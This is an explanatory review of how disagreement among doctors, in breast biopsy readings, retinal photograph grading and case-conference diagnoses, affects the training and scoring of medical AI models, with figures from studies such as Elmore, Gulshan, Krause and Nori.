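Pathologists are much more likely to give the same answer twice on some other tasks. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a worldwide course in estimating what share of tumour cells carry a protein called PD-L1, an estimate that helps doctors choose a treatment. Participants scored 15 samples on two consecutive days, and gave the same answer 95.9% of the time when judging whether at least 1% of cells carried the protein and 91.4% of the time when the cut-off was 50%. They had just been through the same training and may have remembered the samples,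 so the comparison favours them. Their task also had a stated numerical cut-off, whereas Elmore and colleagues gave their participants no definitions.

Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53% to suggest that occasion noise might explain 20–40% of the unexplained variation in physicians' grades of chatbot answers. That is a guess, since grading a written reply differs from reading a slide, and atypia is the category where pathologists agree least with their own earlier readings.

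### Depression, tumour scans and pneumonia

Clinicians also disagree on psychiatric diagnoses. Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, field trials in the United States and Canada compared separate assessments of the same patients. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, kappa for the 23 diagnoses ranged from below 0.20 for the least reliable to 0.60–0.79 for the most reliable. It was only 0.28 for major depression, even though clinicians had structured criteria.

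For comparison, the counts in Elmore and colleagues' study give a kappa of 0.66 between the pathologists and the panel across all four categories, and 0.45 for atypia against the other three categories. A slide stays the same between readings, but a patient in the trials may feel better or describe the illness differently at a second interview, so some of the disagreement about depression may come from the patients rather than the clinicians.

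In clinical trials, radiologists who read scans to judge whether a tumour has responded to treatment disagree about 30–40% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas describe this rate as steady across specialties and across the different rules for defining a response. The rate is not corrected for chance, so it can be compared with the 25% in the biopsy study but not with the kappas. Two radiologists who follow the same rules can still disagree about a tumour near the cut-off if their measurements differ slightly.

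Some of these differences come from skill. *The logic of medical reasoning* cites a finding that variation in skill can explain 44% of the variation in diagnostic decisions about pneumonia. To the extent that skill explains a disagreement, one answer is better than the other, and a model could improve by learning from the better readers. The paper also describes physicians who give different diagnoses to two patients with the same complaint, history and examination findings because of the circumstances on the day.

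It is unclear how common each kind of noise is. Borgohain and Mariathas report that Dlugos and colleagues found pattern noise in 7 of the 14 studies they reviewed, but that count does not show how much of a typical disagreement pattern noise explains. The repeat readings of biopsies provide that proportion for one task.

### Models scored on biopsy slides

*Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* (Mercan, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) compared a model with 87 pathologists who had read digital images of the same 240 biopsies. The model labelled each patch of tissue by type and measured how the tissue changed from the inside of a duct to the outside. It then decided whether the biopsy showed invasive cancer. If not, it decided whether the tissue was abnormal or benign and, if it was abnormal, whether it was DCIS or atypia.

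The model did better than the pathologists at telling DCIS from atypia, which they find especially difficult. It recognised 89% of the DCIS and 80% of the atypia, compared with 70% and 82% for the pathologists. It did worse on invasive cancer, finding 70% of cases compared with their 84%. When separating abnormal from benign tissue, it caught more of the abnormal samples (85% against 72%) but correctly identified fewer of the benign ones (45% against 62%). The paper also reports that the pathologists were 81% accurate on this decision. That figure can't come from the same set of cases, because their overall accuracy must lie between their 62% and 72% rates for the two groups, so this comparison is uncertain.

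The model had two advantages over the pathologists, so its better result on DCIS and atypia does not establish that it read tissue more accurately. It saw only the regions that the experts had marked as showing the diagnosis, while the pathologists had to find them on the whole slide. It also learned from the panel's answers and could pick up where these experts drew the line between diagnoses, which nobody had told the pathologists. The result does show that a model can match a panel more often than a typical pathologist does, so the pathologists' agreement with the panel did not cap its score. *HATNet* (2020) describes another model trained on these slides. They contain only about 100 marked regions of atypia, so one region changes a score on atypia by about a percentage point.

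Research on prostate biopsies found models closer to the pathologists' level. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review, describes a test on 100 biopsies in which 13 pathologists and two trainees had a median kappa of 0.82 against a panel of three specialists, and a deep learning system had 0.85. The system's interval of 0.78 to 0.91 includes 0.82, so the system and the readers may be equally good. In another study, pairwise kappas among 23 specialists ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, and the model reached 0.62.

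Neither comparison followed a model over time as training data and methods improved, so these results don't show whether models stop improving once they match pathologists.

The most recent evidence on breast tissue comes from Hernandez and colleagues, whose models scored well below expert level. They tested four foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on millions of tissue images, on 547 slides from the public BRACS dataset. The models separated benign, atypical and malignant slides fairly well overall, but their F1 for atypia was only 0.40–0.43. Practising pathologists had an F1 of 0.58 for atypia, calculated from the counts in Elmore and colleagues' study, though on different slides. The models gave too mild a diagnosis to 50–60% of DCIS slides, compared with 13% for the pathologists.

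BRACS labels each slide by its most severe lesion, so a slide with atypia beside a small area of DCIS is labeled "DCIS". Only 39% of the slides on which experts had marked atypical ductal hyperplasia carried that label. But Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the main problem is classifying a lesion rather than finding it. Removing the malignant slides with marked atypia from the training data did not weaken the models' tendency to read atypical tissue as malignant. Showing the models only the marked lesion made them better at telling benign from atypical tissue but not at the three finer boundaries. Training a separate classifier for each boundary, using labels for individual lesions, improved all four, some substantially. The lesion labels alone did not explain the gain, since a single classifier trained on the same labels to choose among all seven tissue types improved only one boundary.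 Experts had also supplied the lesion labels, so the models still had room to improve without any increase in expert agreement.

Slides with several types of lesion may also lower the models' scores. At a second hospital, a pathologist had chosen slides that each contained a single type, and on these the models ranked DCIS above atypical ductal hyperplasia in 92–96% of random pairs. On BRACS, they did so in 61–65% of pairs when the DCIS slides also contained marked atypia. However, the hospital's slides may also have been clearer examples, which could explain the gap.

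One result better fits the idea that some slides are ambiguous. All four models misclassified the same 40% of atypical slides, but only 6% of benign ones. Those slides may be hard for anyone to classify, or the models may have learned the same faults from the same labels. Asking several pathologists to reread the slides would help distinguish the two explanations.

A fixed model normally gives the same answer when it sees the same image twice, which pathologists do not always do, but models can do worse on images from another hospital. The models' specificity, the share of harmless slides they correctly cleared at a fixed threshold, fell from about 50% on BRACS to between 0% and 7% at the second hospital. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how the hospitals produce their images, a cause unrelated to disagreement among pathologists.

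### Using patients' later health as the reference

A panel's opinion would matter less if researchers could check whether each woman later developed cancer. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge there is no evidence that their panel predicts clinical outcomes better than the participating pathologists do. A model that matched the panel perfectly might therefore be no better for patients than an ordinary pathologist.

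No one can tell from a woman's later health whether a particular slide contained atypia. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 women with atypia develop cancer within ten years, compared with 3 of every 100 without it. Even if a pathologist classified every slide correctly, scoring the diagnoses against these outcomes would count 90 of every 100 atypia diagnoses as mistakes.

*Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes a study in which thirteen breast specialists from the United Kingdom and Ireland read ten biopsies for atypia after local groups of pathologists had failed to agree on them. After their own readings, the specialists discussed the biopsies again in two online meetings. Hernandez and colleagues note that experts reach only fair agreement on atypia in columnar cell lesions, the kind this study examined. Doctors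 had already removed more tissue from all ten women with a vacuum-assisted needle procedure and found no remaining atypia or cancer, and each woman's first yearly mammogram was normal. These outcomes could not settle whether the original biopsies showed atypia, because a woman with a small area of atypia may also have nothing further to find.

Once a surgeon removes tissue that a pathologist has diagnosed as DCIS, nobody can observe whether it would have become invasive. If the woman stays healthy, the surgery may have worked, or she may never have needed it.

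Follow-up is more useful for comparing groups. Researchers could collect slides that the panel called atypia and most pathologists called benign, then compare those women's later cancer rate with that of women whose slides everyone called benign. A higher rate in the disputed group would give some support to the panel's stricter reading. With the invented risks above, a study would need about 190 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Elmore and colleagues had only 72 atypia cases.

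Researchers could also follow women who postpone surgery. Because their lesions remain in place, doctors can see which ones progress, and researchers could eventually test whether a model or a panel predicts progression better. Hernandez and colleagues cite the COMET trial, which randomly assigned women with low-risk DCIS to surgery or active monitoring and found that monitoring was not inferior in the rate of invasive cancer after two years. However, two years is short for such slow-growing lesions. The trial also admitted only women with DCIS of grade 1 or 2, and pathologists disagree about grade. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* lists kappas from 0.23 to 0.78 for DCIS grading across studies, most of them below 0.60.

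## Retinal photographs: training on labels from doctors who disagree

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early, so screening programmes photograph the retina and a trained reader grades the picture. From 2016, researchers at Google trained models to do the grading. On one set of photographs, they compared the grades given by single doctors, by majority vote and by specialists who had discussed their disagreements. With more than 100,000 labelled images, compared with 240 slides in the main breast biopsy study, they could examine how disagreement affects a model's training as well as its score.

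### The five-step scale and how often graders differ

Most of this research uses the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale. An eye with no visible damage has "no retinopathy". "Mild" disease means only microaneurysms, tiny red dots where the wall of a capillary bulges. "Severe" disease means extensive damage, such as many haemorrhages in all four quarters of the retina, and "moderate" covers everything between mild and severe. In "proliferative" disease, abnormal new vessels have grown or bled. The most important boundary is between mild and moderate, because eyes with moderate or worse disease, which researchers call "referable", need closer follow-up or a specialist. A small haemorrhage also looks like a red dot, so one doctor may call an eye mild and another moderate because of a single spot.

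*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded a photograph again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Doctors thus disagreed with each other on 44.6% of readings and with themselves on 29.3% of repeat readings, which suggests that about two-thirds of the disagreement between two doctors is occasion noise. For atypia in breast biopsies, the share was about four-fifths.

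Doctors agree much more often on whether an eye is referable. The agreement rate was 95.5% for the photographs used to train Google's first model. But most people in a screening programme have healthy eyes, which are easy to agree on. In a test set from American clinics, an average of 97.4% of the eight ophthalmologists agreed on each eye that was not referable, but only 77.7% agreed on each referable one. All eight agreed on only 19.6% of the referable eyes.

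*Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* found a similar pattern among 15 optometrists and 8 ophthalmologists. Their grades matched the dataset's 64.8% of the time, and their referral decisions matched 86.3% of the time. Their grades matched least often for moderate disease, at 37.5%.

### Training and testing on majority grades

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained a neural network on 128,175 photographs from the United States and India. A pool of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded each photograph three to seven times. The researchers tested the network on 9,963 photographs from American clinics and 1,748 from French hospitals. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each test photograph, and an eye counted as referable if at least half of them called it referable.

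Such a model is usually scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen referable eye above a randomly chosen non-referable one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.991 on the American photographs and 0.990 on the French ones. At a setting that kept false alarms low, it found 90.3% of the referable eyes in the American set and cleared 98.1% of the others. The ophthalmologists' 77.7% and 97.4% are in effect the same measures for a typical panel member. The network therefore matched the panel's majority verdict more often than a typical member did, even though each member's own vote counted towards that verdict.

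Gulshan and colleagues also tested how much the number of grades per photograph matters. They randomly discarded grades from the training photographs, in some cases leaving only one per photograph, and trained new networks on the rest. Networks trained with more grades per photograph did no better. They then kept one network fixed and discarded grades from the photographs used to score it, which originally had 4.5 grades each on average. With a single grade per photograph, the same network's specificity (the share of non-referable eyes it clears) appeared 36% worse when it was set to find 97% of referable eyes.

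An invented example shows why the loss is so large. Suppose one doctor marks 300 eyes as referable, but 30 of them are healthy. To find 97% of the 300, the network must flag 291, including at least 21 of the 30 healthy eyes. If those 30 look like any other healthy eyes, the network must flag about 70% of all healthy eyes to include 70% of them. Its specificity falls to about 30%, although it can distinguish referable eyes from healthy ones as well as before.

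In this case, the doctors' disagreement did little harm to what the model learned but greatly lowered its measured accuracy. However, both experiments treated the ophthalmologists' combined grades as correct, so neither could reveal mistakes that most of them shared. Gulshan and colleagues warn that their model may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss.

### What adjudication changed

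In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs of adequate quality, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The table compares everyone with the specialists' final grades on whether an eye had moderate or worse disease.

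| Grader | Diseased eyes found | Other eyes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One retina specialist, before discussion | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of the three specialists, before discussion | 88% | 99% |
| One ophthalmologist | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% | 98% |
| Google's 2017 model | 97% | 92% |

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 eyes that they later agreed had moderate or worse disease, and it had graded 22 of these as having no retinopathy. Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, 97 of them to a more severe grade. If the original errors had been random, far more of the corrections should have lowered the grade, especially since most of the eyes were healthy. The specialists evidently shared a tendency to miss small signs, which a vote cannot correct. If each doctor overlooks a faint dot 60% of the time, a majority of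 three will overlook it 65% of the time.

A retina specialist reviewed 193 photographs where the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the final grade. The most common cause of the difference was a missed microaneurysm (36%), followed by image artifacts such as dust on the lens (20%) and confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage (16%).

Other disputes arose because the scale's written definitions did not always settle a grade, for example when an eye had numerous haemorrhages and could be moderate or severe. The specialists agreed on more exact boundaries and said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. Some of the reference answers therefore follow conventions that the three ophthalmologists did not know, which may explain part of the ophthalmologists' lower scores. The specialists reviewed only the photographs on which they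 had disagreed, so if all three had missed a sign, the eye stayed labelled "no retinopathy".

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of the model against both the majority vote and the adjudicated grades. These are the AUCs for moderate or worse disease:

| Reference answer | 2016 model | 2016 model with sharper images | 2017 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
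| Adjudicated grade | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Adjudicating the reference labels did not change the best model's score, but it lowered the oldest model's, so the measured total improvement was 0.044 instead of 0.034. The arithmetic for noisy reference answers predicts this increase, although the measured gain from sharper images alone shrank.

For mild or worse disease, sharper images appeared to raise the AUC by less than one point when the researchers used the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the adjudicated grades. This is probably because microaneurysms are so small. One may fill a pixel or less in the 2016 model's images but about seven pixels in the sharper ones. Detecting these dots does little to raise a model's measured accuracy if the doctors who set the reference answers missed them.

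Poor reference answers can therefore hold back a model indirectly, by leading its developers to reject a change that works. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated grades to decide which changes to keep and to set the model's thresholds. They adjudicated only 3,737 photographs for this, or 0.22% of the development set, and trained the model on 1.6 million others with ordinary labels. The 2017 model also had more training data and a newer design, and they did not measure how much of the final improvement came from adjudication. They also did not test whether adjudicating the training labels would have helped further.

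### How a network can outperform its teachers

Guan and colleagues show that a network can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with known correct answers, and changed a chosen share of the training labels to a random wrong digit. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

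Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 images of sevens, and 80% of the labels are wrong. About 200 images are labelled "7", and about 89 are labelled with each of the other nine digits. Nothing in an image shows whether its label is wrong, so the network cannot learn a rule for the errors. Unless it memorises individual images, it does best by giving every image that looks like a seven roughly a 20% chance of being a seven and a 9% chance of being each other digit. If it must give one answer, it therefore answers seven. In effect, it takes a vote across many similar images, even though each image has only one label.

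Training on such labels requires far more data. Guan and colleagues used information theory to estimate that 60,000 labels of this quality carry about as much information as 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar result. By the same formula, a yes-or-no label that is right 90% of the time should carry about half as much information as a correct one, if both answers are equally common. A developer can compensate for random errors at that rate by collecting roughly twice as many labels.

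The researchers limit their conclusion to random labeling errors, but doctors' errors often aren't random. Suppose that 1,000 photographs each show one faint microaneurysm, a different doctor labels each photograph, and doctors notice the microaneurysm 40% of the time. The network learns to give such photographs a 40% chance of the correct label, "mild", and a 60% chance of "no retinopathy". If it always gives the likelier answer, it will be wrong on all 1,000 photographs, although the doctors were right on 400.

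The network's 40% is still useful if doctors call only 2% of truly healthy eyes mild. Researchers with a small set of adjudicated photographs can see that an estimate of 40% usually means disease, and they can set the model to report disease above a lower threshold, such as 20%. Krause and colleagues similarly used adjudicated grades to set thresholds that would catch a high share of diseased eyes. This may be why their model missed only 6 of 210 diseased eyes, while each ophthalmologist missed 50 or more. The model also raised 123 false alarms, compared with about 14 to 40 for each ophthalmologist, and the researchers judged its overall performance to be about equal to that of individual doctors.

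No threshold helps if none of the doctors can see the sign. They would then label those photographs "mild" no more often than photographs of healthy eyes, and the model would have nothing to learn from. Conversely, a speck on a dirty lens can appear in many photographs, and if doctors keep reading it as a microaneurysm, the model learns to do so too.

### Modelling each doctor separately

Researchers usually average conflicting labels before training, which discards the information about who gave which label. Guan and colleagues kept that information by giving one network 31 sets of outputs, one for each of the 30 ophthalmologists who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for everyone else. The network learned to predict how each doctor would grade a photograph, and the researchers averaged the 31 predictions. If one doctor habitually calls a doubtful dot a haemorrhage, the network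 can learn this as that doctor's habit without learning to treat such dots as haemorrhages in general.

The test set was 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had adjudicated, and no one who had graded them contributed training labels. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion assigned the wrong grade, out of five, to 23.83% of the photographs. Predicting each doctor's grade separately reduced this error to 21.86%, and learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it to 20.58%. An established statistical method, which estimates each doctor's reliability and corrects the labels before training, reduced the average-opinion network's error by only 0.09 percentage points.

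The final network matched the adjudicated grade 79% of the time, while two doctors agreed with each other 55.4% of the time. These figures come from different photographs, and Guan and colleagues do not report how the individual doctors scored on the adjudicated ones, so their digit experiment is clearer evidence that a network can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. The training procedure also gives more weight to doctors whose predicted grades match their colleagues', so it could not identify a doctor who was right when most of the others were wrong.

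Training on finer labels improved referral decisions more than modelling and weighting the doctors did. When the researchers trained the average-opinion network on all five grades instead of only on whether an eye was referable, its AUC for referral rose from 0.956 to 0.971. Modelling and weighting the doctors added another 0.003. Two doctors agree less often on five grades than on two, so the gain from five-grade labels shows that a low agreement rate does not by itself make labels less useful for training.

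### Predicting which photographs doctors will dispute

If disagreement depends partly on the photograph, a model should be able to predict it. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a similar collection of retinal photographs, most with one to three grades each. Doctors were split over whether the eye was referable on more than 20% of the images. The paper measured disagreement as the probability that two grades drawn at random from a photograph's grades would differ. A model trained to separate photographs with high disagreement from those with low disagreement achieved an AUC of 0.78.

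A simpler approach trains a model to predict the grade and treats its uncertainty as a sign that doctors will disagree. This scored 0.73, or 0.77 after improvements. Raghu and colleagues attribute the difference to information the model lacks. Suppose two groups of patients have identical photographs, but doctors who also see their records agree that everyone in one group is ill and everyone in the other is healthy. A model that sees only the photographs should be uncertain about the grade. Using that uncertainty to predict disagreement would give the wrong answer, whereas a model trained on disagreement itself would learn that the doctors agree.

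They then tested the model on a smaller set of photographs with adjudicated grades. Most of these also had more than ten individual grades, mainly from specialists. The model's disagreement score predicted whether the majority of those grades would differ from the adjudicated one, with an AUC of 0.81. The researchers also ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades were from the adjudicated grade. The model matched this ranking about as accurately as a ranking based on five doctors' grades did. A clinic could use such a model to decide which patients should get a second opinion, although the paper did not test whether patients would benefit.

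An AUC of 0.78 is well above chance, so disputes in this task are partly concentrated on recognisable photographs. As the example of blurred scans showed, concentrated disputes can put the ceiling closer to the agreement rate than scattered mistakes would. But some disputed photographs can still be decided. Raghu and colleagues show one photograph that every doctor graded "no retinopathy" and another that received a wide spread of grades. After discussion, the adjudicated grade for both was "no retinopathy".

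Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disputes were predictable here because the task is structured and the difficulty of an image is a strong signal. Their own attempt to predict disputes over chatbot answers from surface features reached only 0.58.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now study this problem directly with public datasets. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses 3,100 retinal photographs graded both by community health workers and by expert consensus, so researchers can train models on the health workers' noisy grades and score them against the experts' better ones. It also uses a large public collection that more than ten ophthalmologists helped to relabel.

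Studies of screening tools still use different reference standards. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* relied on a single ophthalmologist with more than fifteen years of experience. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two optometrists graded each patient and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. If both optometrists overlooked a faint microaneurysm, the specialist would not have seen the case. Given Krause and colleagues' findings on missed signs, these designs probably make some correct AI detections look like false alarms.

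*ReticularNet* covers another retinal task, outlining deposits called reticular pseudodrusen. Four ophthalmologists' outlines barely overlapped, with average scores of 0.02 to 0.19 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Three of the four agreed significantly more with the model than with their colleagues. The model's overlap with the ophthalmologists was also low, at 0.03 to 0.21, so their greater agreement with it is weak evidence that it did the task well.

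Even perfectly consistent doctors could give different grades if they used different versions of the rules. Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, converted four published grading texts into exact rules and applied them to every possible combination of findings. The texts leave gaps, which doctors fill without noticing but software cannot fill. In the international scale's 2017 table, every grade from mild to severe requires microaneurysms, so an eye with only a haemorrhage has no grade. England's 2025 definitions give no retinopathy grade to an eye whose only finding is a hard exudate, a yellow deposit that leaks from damaged vessels.

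Rovai and Rovai then applied the English text and the 2017 table to 927 photographs on which annotators had already marked the visible signs. In one of the three datasets, the two texts gave opposite referral decisions for 26.8% of the eyes for which both gave a decision. Because the researchers applied the texts literally, this figure does not measure how often doctors disagree. But when the texts conflicted, the decisions of classifiers trained on labels from one text matched that text, so scoring them against the other would understate how well they had learned.

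Those referral figures assume that none of the eyes had a thickened retina, a sign of diabetic swelling at the centre of vision. A single colour photograph does not show thickening, so doctors who see only the photograph cannot reliably diagnose the swelling, however many of them grade it. When Rovai and Rovai dropped the assumption, they could no longer say whether the English text and the others disagreed on any eye. Gulshan and colleagues and Krause and colleagues had both used hard exudates near the centre of the retina as a proxy for swelling. Reliable diagnosis needs stereoscopic photographs or optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Krause and colleagues recommend using these scans to set the reference answer.

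## Hard diagnoses whose answer was later confirmed

Doctors sometimes disagree about an illness that a later test identifies with little doubt. The best-known published examples are the case conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which have appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine since 1923. A presenter describes a patient's history, examination and first test results, and an invited physician reasons towards a diagnosis, usually without knowing the answer. The hospital's doctors then report what the patient had. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the published cases as puzzles that end in a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology.

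Confirmation is imperfect because pathologists disagree about borderline tissue, as the breast biopsies showed, and a few cases never get a firm diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, uses a collection whose compilers dropped ten of 310 cases because they lacked a definitive diagnosis or were too long. But a culture that grows one particular bacterium leaves much less room for disagreement than a breast lesion of about 2 millimetres. The journal favours rare and puzzling illnesses, so a score on its cases is weak evidence of accuracy in everyday practice.

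### Generalists and models on the same cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Microsoft turned 304 of these cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and reveals only what the participant asks for. If the participant orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model generates a plausible result, because in pilot runs the reply "Not Available" had given away that the test would not lead to the diagnosis.

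The 21 doctors practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could order as many tests as they liked, but they could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the published cases are online. They gave 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases, spending about 12 minutes on each. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best doctor was right 41% of the time.

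| | Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 playing a panel of five doctors | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several such panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the different case counts do not favour them. The ban on outside sources does favour them, because a generalist with such a patient would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with a single physician or with a whole hospital team. None of the patients was healthy, so a system that suspected a serious disease in everyone would lose no accuracy.

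Even so, the results show why the source of the reference answer matters more than how well doctors agree. If the benchmark had used one generalist's diagnosis as the reference answer for each case, a perfect model would have scored only about 20%, and o3 about 16%, assuming its errors were unrelated to the generalist's. The benchmark used the confirmed diagnosis instead, so the doctors' mistakes did not limit the score.

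### How close a diagnosis has to be

Two doctors may describe the same illness in different words, so someone still has to decide whether an answer matches. Nori and colleagues used o3 to grade answers on a five-point scale written by physicians. They counted a score of 4 or 5 as correct, reasoning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with o3 on five and thought its grades were too strict on four of those. A perfect model might therefore lose a few points because of the grading.

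A looser scoring rule can change the result far more. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, on 143 of the journal's cases. The model read each case up to the point where the invited physician begins, then listed possible diagnoses. Its first suggestion was right in 52% of cases, and the right diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 78.3%. Also counting lists with a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis raised the second figure to 97.9%.

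Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) describe the method in more detail in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the study, which *Science* later published without "superhuman" in the title. Two physicians separately gave each list a Bond score, where 0 means that nothing on the list was close and 5 means that the list contained the exact diagnosis. In one case, the patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model ranked anthrax first and the correct infection third, which earned a 5.

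The two physicians gave the same score to 84% of the lists (kappa 0.66) and settled the rest by discussion. The journal had printed each patient's diagnosis, so they disagreed only about how close a list came to it. They agreed at a similar rate, 87%, on whether the model had chosen the right next test, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly all the choices earned the top score.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

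The journal has a paywall, but developers may still have trained their models on its cases. The training text for o1-preview ends in October 2023. The model listed the right diagnosis for 87 of 109 cases (79.8%) published before then and 25 of 34 (73.5%) published after. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference, but with only 34 later cases, the test could easily have missed a real drop of 10 or even 20 points.

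Other checks support this. Nori and colleagues hid the 56 most recent cases from their developers until the method was final, and most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended. The simulated panel did about as well on them as on the other 248. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) also found similar performance on newer cases.

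Unpublished cases avoid the problem. Brodeur and colleagues used six cases from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. The owners had kept these cases private to prevent memorisation. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for doctors with conventional resources. The estimated gap was very uncertain because there were so few cases, and its interval ran from just below zero to 41 points.

### Patients whose diagnosis is less certain

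Real patients' diagnoses are seldom as firm as the journal's. Brodeur and colleagues also studied 76 patients from the emergency room of a Boston hospital. Two physicians independently read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and resolved their differences in person to set the reference diagnosis. That diagnosis is still an opinion, but the physicians knew how the illness had developed when they formed it.

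At each of three stages, two other physicians and the model o1 saw only what the hospital had on file by then, and each listed up to five diagnoses. The physicians who had set the reference answers then graded the lists without knowing the source of each. The table shows the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
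| Arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led the better physician by nine patients on arrival and two by admission. The model and both physicians improved as more information came in, but the physicians improved more, which means much of their early disadvantage came from having little information. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write second opinions, not to make decisions in real time.

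The graders gave identical scores to 54% of these lists, compared with 84% for the journal's cases. The journal lists all came from one strong model and mostly earned high scores. The emergency lists came from two models and two physicians at three stages, which left more room for the graders to differ, so the lower agreement does not necessarily mean that emergency diagnoses are more disputed.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues compared confirmed and unconfirmed answers more directly. They built Dr. CaBot, an AI system that writes up a case in the style of the journal's invited physicians, and gave it the referral letters of 72 patients. All had applied to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose doctors have not found the cause of their illness. The network had fully evaluated and diagnosed 26 of them. For the other 46, it had only reviewed their records and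 suggested a diagnosis.

Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 13 of the 26 confirmed cases (50%) and 33 of the 46 suggested ones (72%), so it agreed more often with experts' opinions than with established diagnoses. The groups are small enough that this could be chance, and patients whose records already suggest an answer may be easier to diagnose. The system and the network's reviewers may also have drawn the same inference, right or wrong, from similar documents, in which case the higher score overstates the system's accuracy. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis. For 26 patients whose letters did not, the system named the specific disease or gene in eight (31%).

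### When graders agree without a confirmed answer

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to written answers in seven studies, and calculated how often two physicians agreed when scoring the same answer. One might expect graders to agree most where a later test has established the answer, and least where they can only judge what to do.

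| Task | Basis for the score | What counted as agreement | Agreement rate | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal's case conferences | Confirmed diagnosis | Within 1 point on the 0–5 Bond scale | 92% | 0.68 |
| Emergency patients | Diagnosis from the full record | Within 1 point on the 0–5 Bond scale | 88% | 0.66 |
| Six unpublished diagnostic cases | 19-point rubric | Within 10% of the maximum | 67% | 0.92 |
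| Management cases | Rubrics based on expert consensus | Within 10% of the maximum, summed over each case | 95% | 0.90 |

The management cases are about what a doctor should do next. In one, the doctor must decide whether to drain fluid from the abdomen and chest of a 50-year-old woman with cirrhosis caused by alcohol, and whether to give her blood products first. No later event can confirm the answer, as with other choices between treatments. Yet the graders agreed on 95% of these cases, more than on the journal's confirmed diagnoses.

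The graders could do so because they only had to judge whether an answer met rubrics that twenty-five physicians had already developed by consensus. They did not have to decide what was best for the patient. High agreement among graders can therefore come from a clear written standard, even if that standard is wrong, as well as from a known fact. The same caution applies when physicians grade chatbot answers against rubrics.

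Conversely, knowing the diagnosis did not guarantee that graders agreed on the six unpublished cases. Only one or two of the 19 points are for the final diagnosis. The rest cover the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Two graders who both know that the patient had an infected heart valve can still disagree about whether a sentence counts as good supporting evidence.

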